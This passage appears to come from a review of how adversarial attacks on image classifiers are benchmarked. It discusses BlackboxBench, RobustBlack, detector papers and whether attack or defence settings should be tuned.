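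Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, argue that attacks need common tests. Researchers had tested new black-box attacks on different models and datasets and compared them with only a few earlier methods, so it was hard to tell which attacks were improvements. The benchmark puts 29 query-based and 30 transfer-based attacks into one code base, with a public leaderboard, and reports 14,950 evaluations. Tuning the attack in each of these evaluations with a 64-trial search on a tenth of the images would multiply the computation by more than seven.

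A fixed test can also predict results under attacks it does not contain. In *RobustBlack*, models that did better against AutoAttack generally did better against 14 black-box attacks. The exception was a model that combines a robust network with an ordinary one. It ranked second against AutoAttack, but several attacks that use ordinary networks as substitutes broke it more often than they broke much older defences.

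Developers know a fixed test in advance, so they can adjust a defence until it does well, and some of the improvement may be specific to that test. The fixed score is also least reliable for unfamiliar kinds of defence, as the k-winners-take-all results show, and those are the defences that most need testing.

One compromise is to give every model the same attacks, setting ranges and number of trials, but let the search choose the settings. The scores are then comparable, and the attack can still adapt. Yao and colleagues' tool works roughly like this, and in repeated runs on the same model its scores had a standard deviation below 0.2 points. However, its limit is in seconds per image, so the results depend on the hardware. On a faster graphics card, an attack that timed out in the original tests might finish and be selected, as NES was on k-winners-take-all when the limit rose from 1 second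 to 30. A limit on the number of model evaluations would avoid this.

It usually makes sense to run the standard attack on every defence, and to add a standard search over attack settings if the defence is new in kind or shows one of the signs described by Pintor and colleagues. A leaderboard could list both scores, with the search budget beside the score from the search.

### Default attacks and tuned defences

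Recent papers often tune the defence and leave the attack alone. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, present a detector that compares an image's features in a neural network with a version of the image whose pixel values they have rounded to prime numbers. A secret string of bits decides whether each value goes up or down. They chose the detector's own settings by grid search, with 36 combinations for the features and 48 for the classifier that makes the final decision. For the attacks, they followed "common practice". Their table of attack settings gives only the perturbation budget for PGD and Square Attack, without a step size, a number of steps or a query limit. (It also prints AutoAttack's budgets as 4/225 and 8/225, where the text has 4/255 and 8/255. Published code would settle which they used.)

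Most of AutoAttack's settings are fixed, although Kaul and colleagues describe it as an ensemble that automatically selects optimal hyperparameters. It also cannot account for a detector unless the tester makes the detector part of the model.

The detector classified at least 95% of images correctly under 12 of 13 such attacks. Kaul and colleagues then built two attacks against the detector itself, which many papers do not do. These attacks try to fool the classifier while keeping the image's features close to those of the original, averaged over guesses at the secret bits. Accuracy fell to between 84% and 90%. A weight λ controls how much the attack prioritizes staying hidden. It is an obvious setting to tune, because the detector catches the image if λ is too low and the classifier still labels it correctly if λ is too high.

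The paper's proofs show that clean and altered images differ by a measurable margin if certain assumptions about the network hold. They do not prove how accurate this detector is on these images, so such a search is still needed.

*RobustBlack* used default attack settings because it aimed to test the attacks in their standard configurations. This is reasonable for comparing published tools, but it gives weaker support to the paper's broader finding that advanced black-box attacks struggle even against simple adversarial training. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the best black-box attack, Square Attack with 1,000 queries, succeeded on 16% of images, while AutoAttack succeeded on 44%. Each black-box attack therefore missed most of the images that were vulnerable.

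To rule out a shortage of computing, *RobustBlack* gave two attacks four times their usual computing budget. One of them, TREMBA, runs NES on the inputs of a network that generates perturbations, with 20 samples per step and a sampling width of 1. Its success rate rose from 3.6% to 5.2% with four times as many steps. The other attack did not improve. In a separate test with a perturbation budget of 16/255, five times as many steps raised the success of the transfer attacks on the robust model by at most about 3 points. So more steps would not have helped much, but the tests do not show whether a different sampling width or sample count would have helped more.

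Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, tune the training of the defended model. They use NSGA-II, the genetic algorithm with which Mao and colleagues searched for attacks, to find a learning rate, momentum, weight decay and batch size that make the model robust to both transfer-based and query-based attacks. Lowering the learning rate improved robustness to transfer-based attacks by up to 64%, while raising it improved robustness to query-based attacks by up to 28%.

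They explain the opposite effects by how smooth the loss is. If an attacker needs to raise the loss by c, the gradient has length ‖g‖ and the largest curvature is σ, then the smallest successful perturbation δ satisfies

$$\|\delta\| \;\ge\; \frac{c}{\|g\|} - \frac{2\sigma c^2}{\|g\|^3}$$

With c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 10, this guarantees a perturbation of at least 0.08 when σ is 10, but only 0.02 when σ is 40. High learning rates tend to produce smoother models, so an attacker has to change inputs more to fool them. Low learning rates produce less smooth models, whose gradients differ more from those of the attacker's substitute, so adversarial examples made on the substitute often fail against them.

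Increasing the smallest perturbation that fools a model can raise its true robust accuracy. Resistance to transferred examples, however, mostly means that those examples miss the model's weaknesses, and Zimmer and Karame report that the same models are easier to break with queries.

The selection problem also occurs in reverse when developers choose training settings to maximise the robust accuracy measured with one fixed attack. Their search may raise the true robust accuracy, or only the number of adversarial examples that the attack misses. The more settings they try, the more likely they are to pick a model on which that attack happens to work poorly. Tuning the attack afterwards on the chosen model would show how much of the gain remains.
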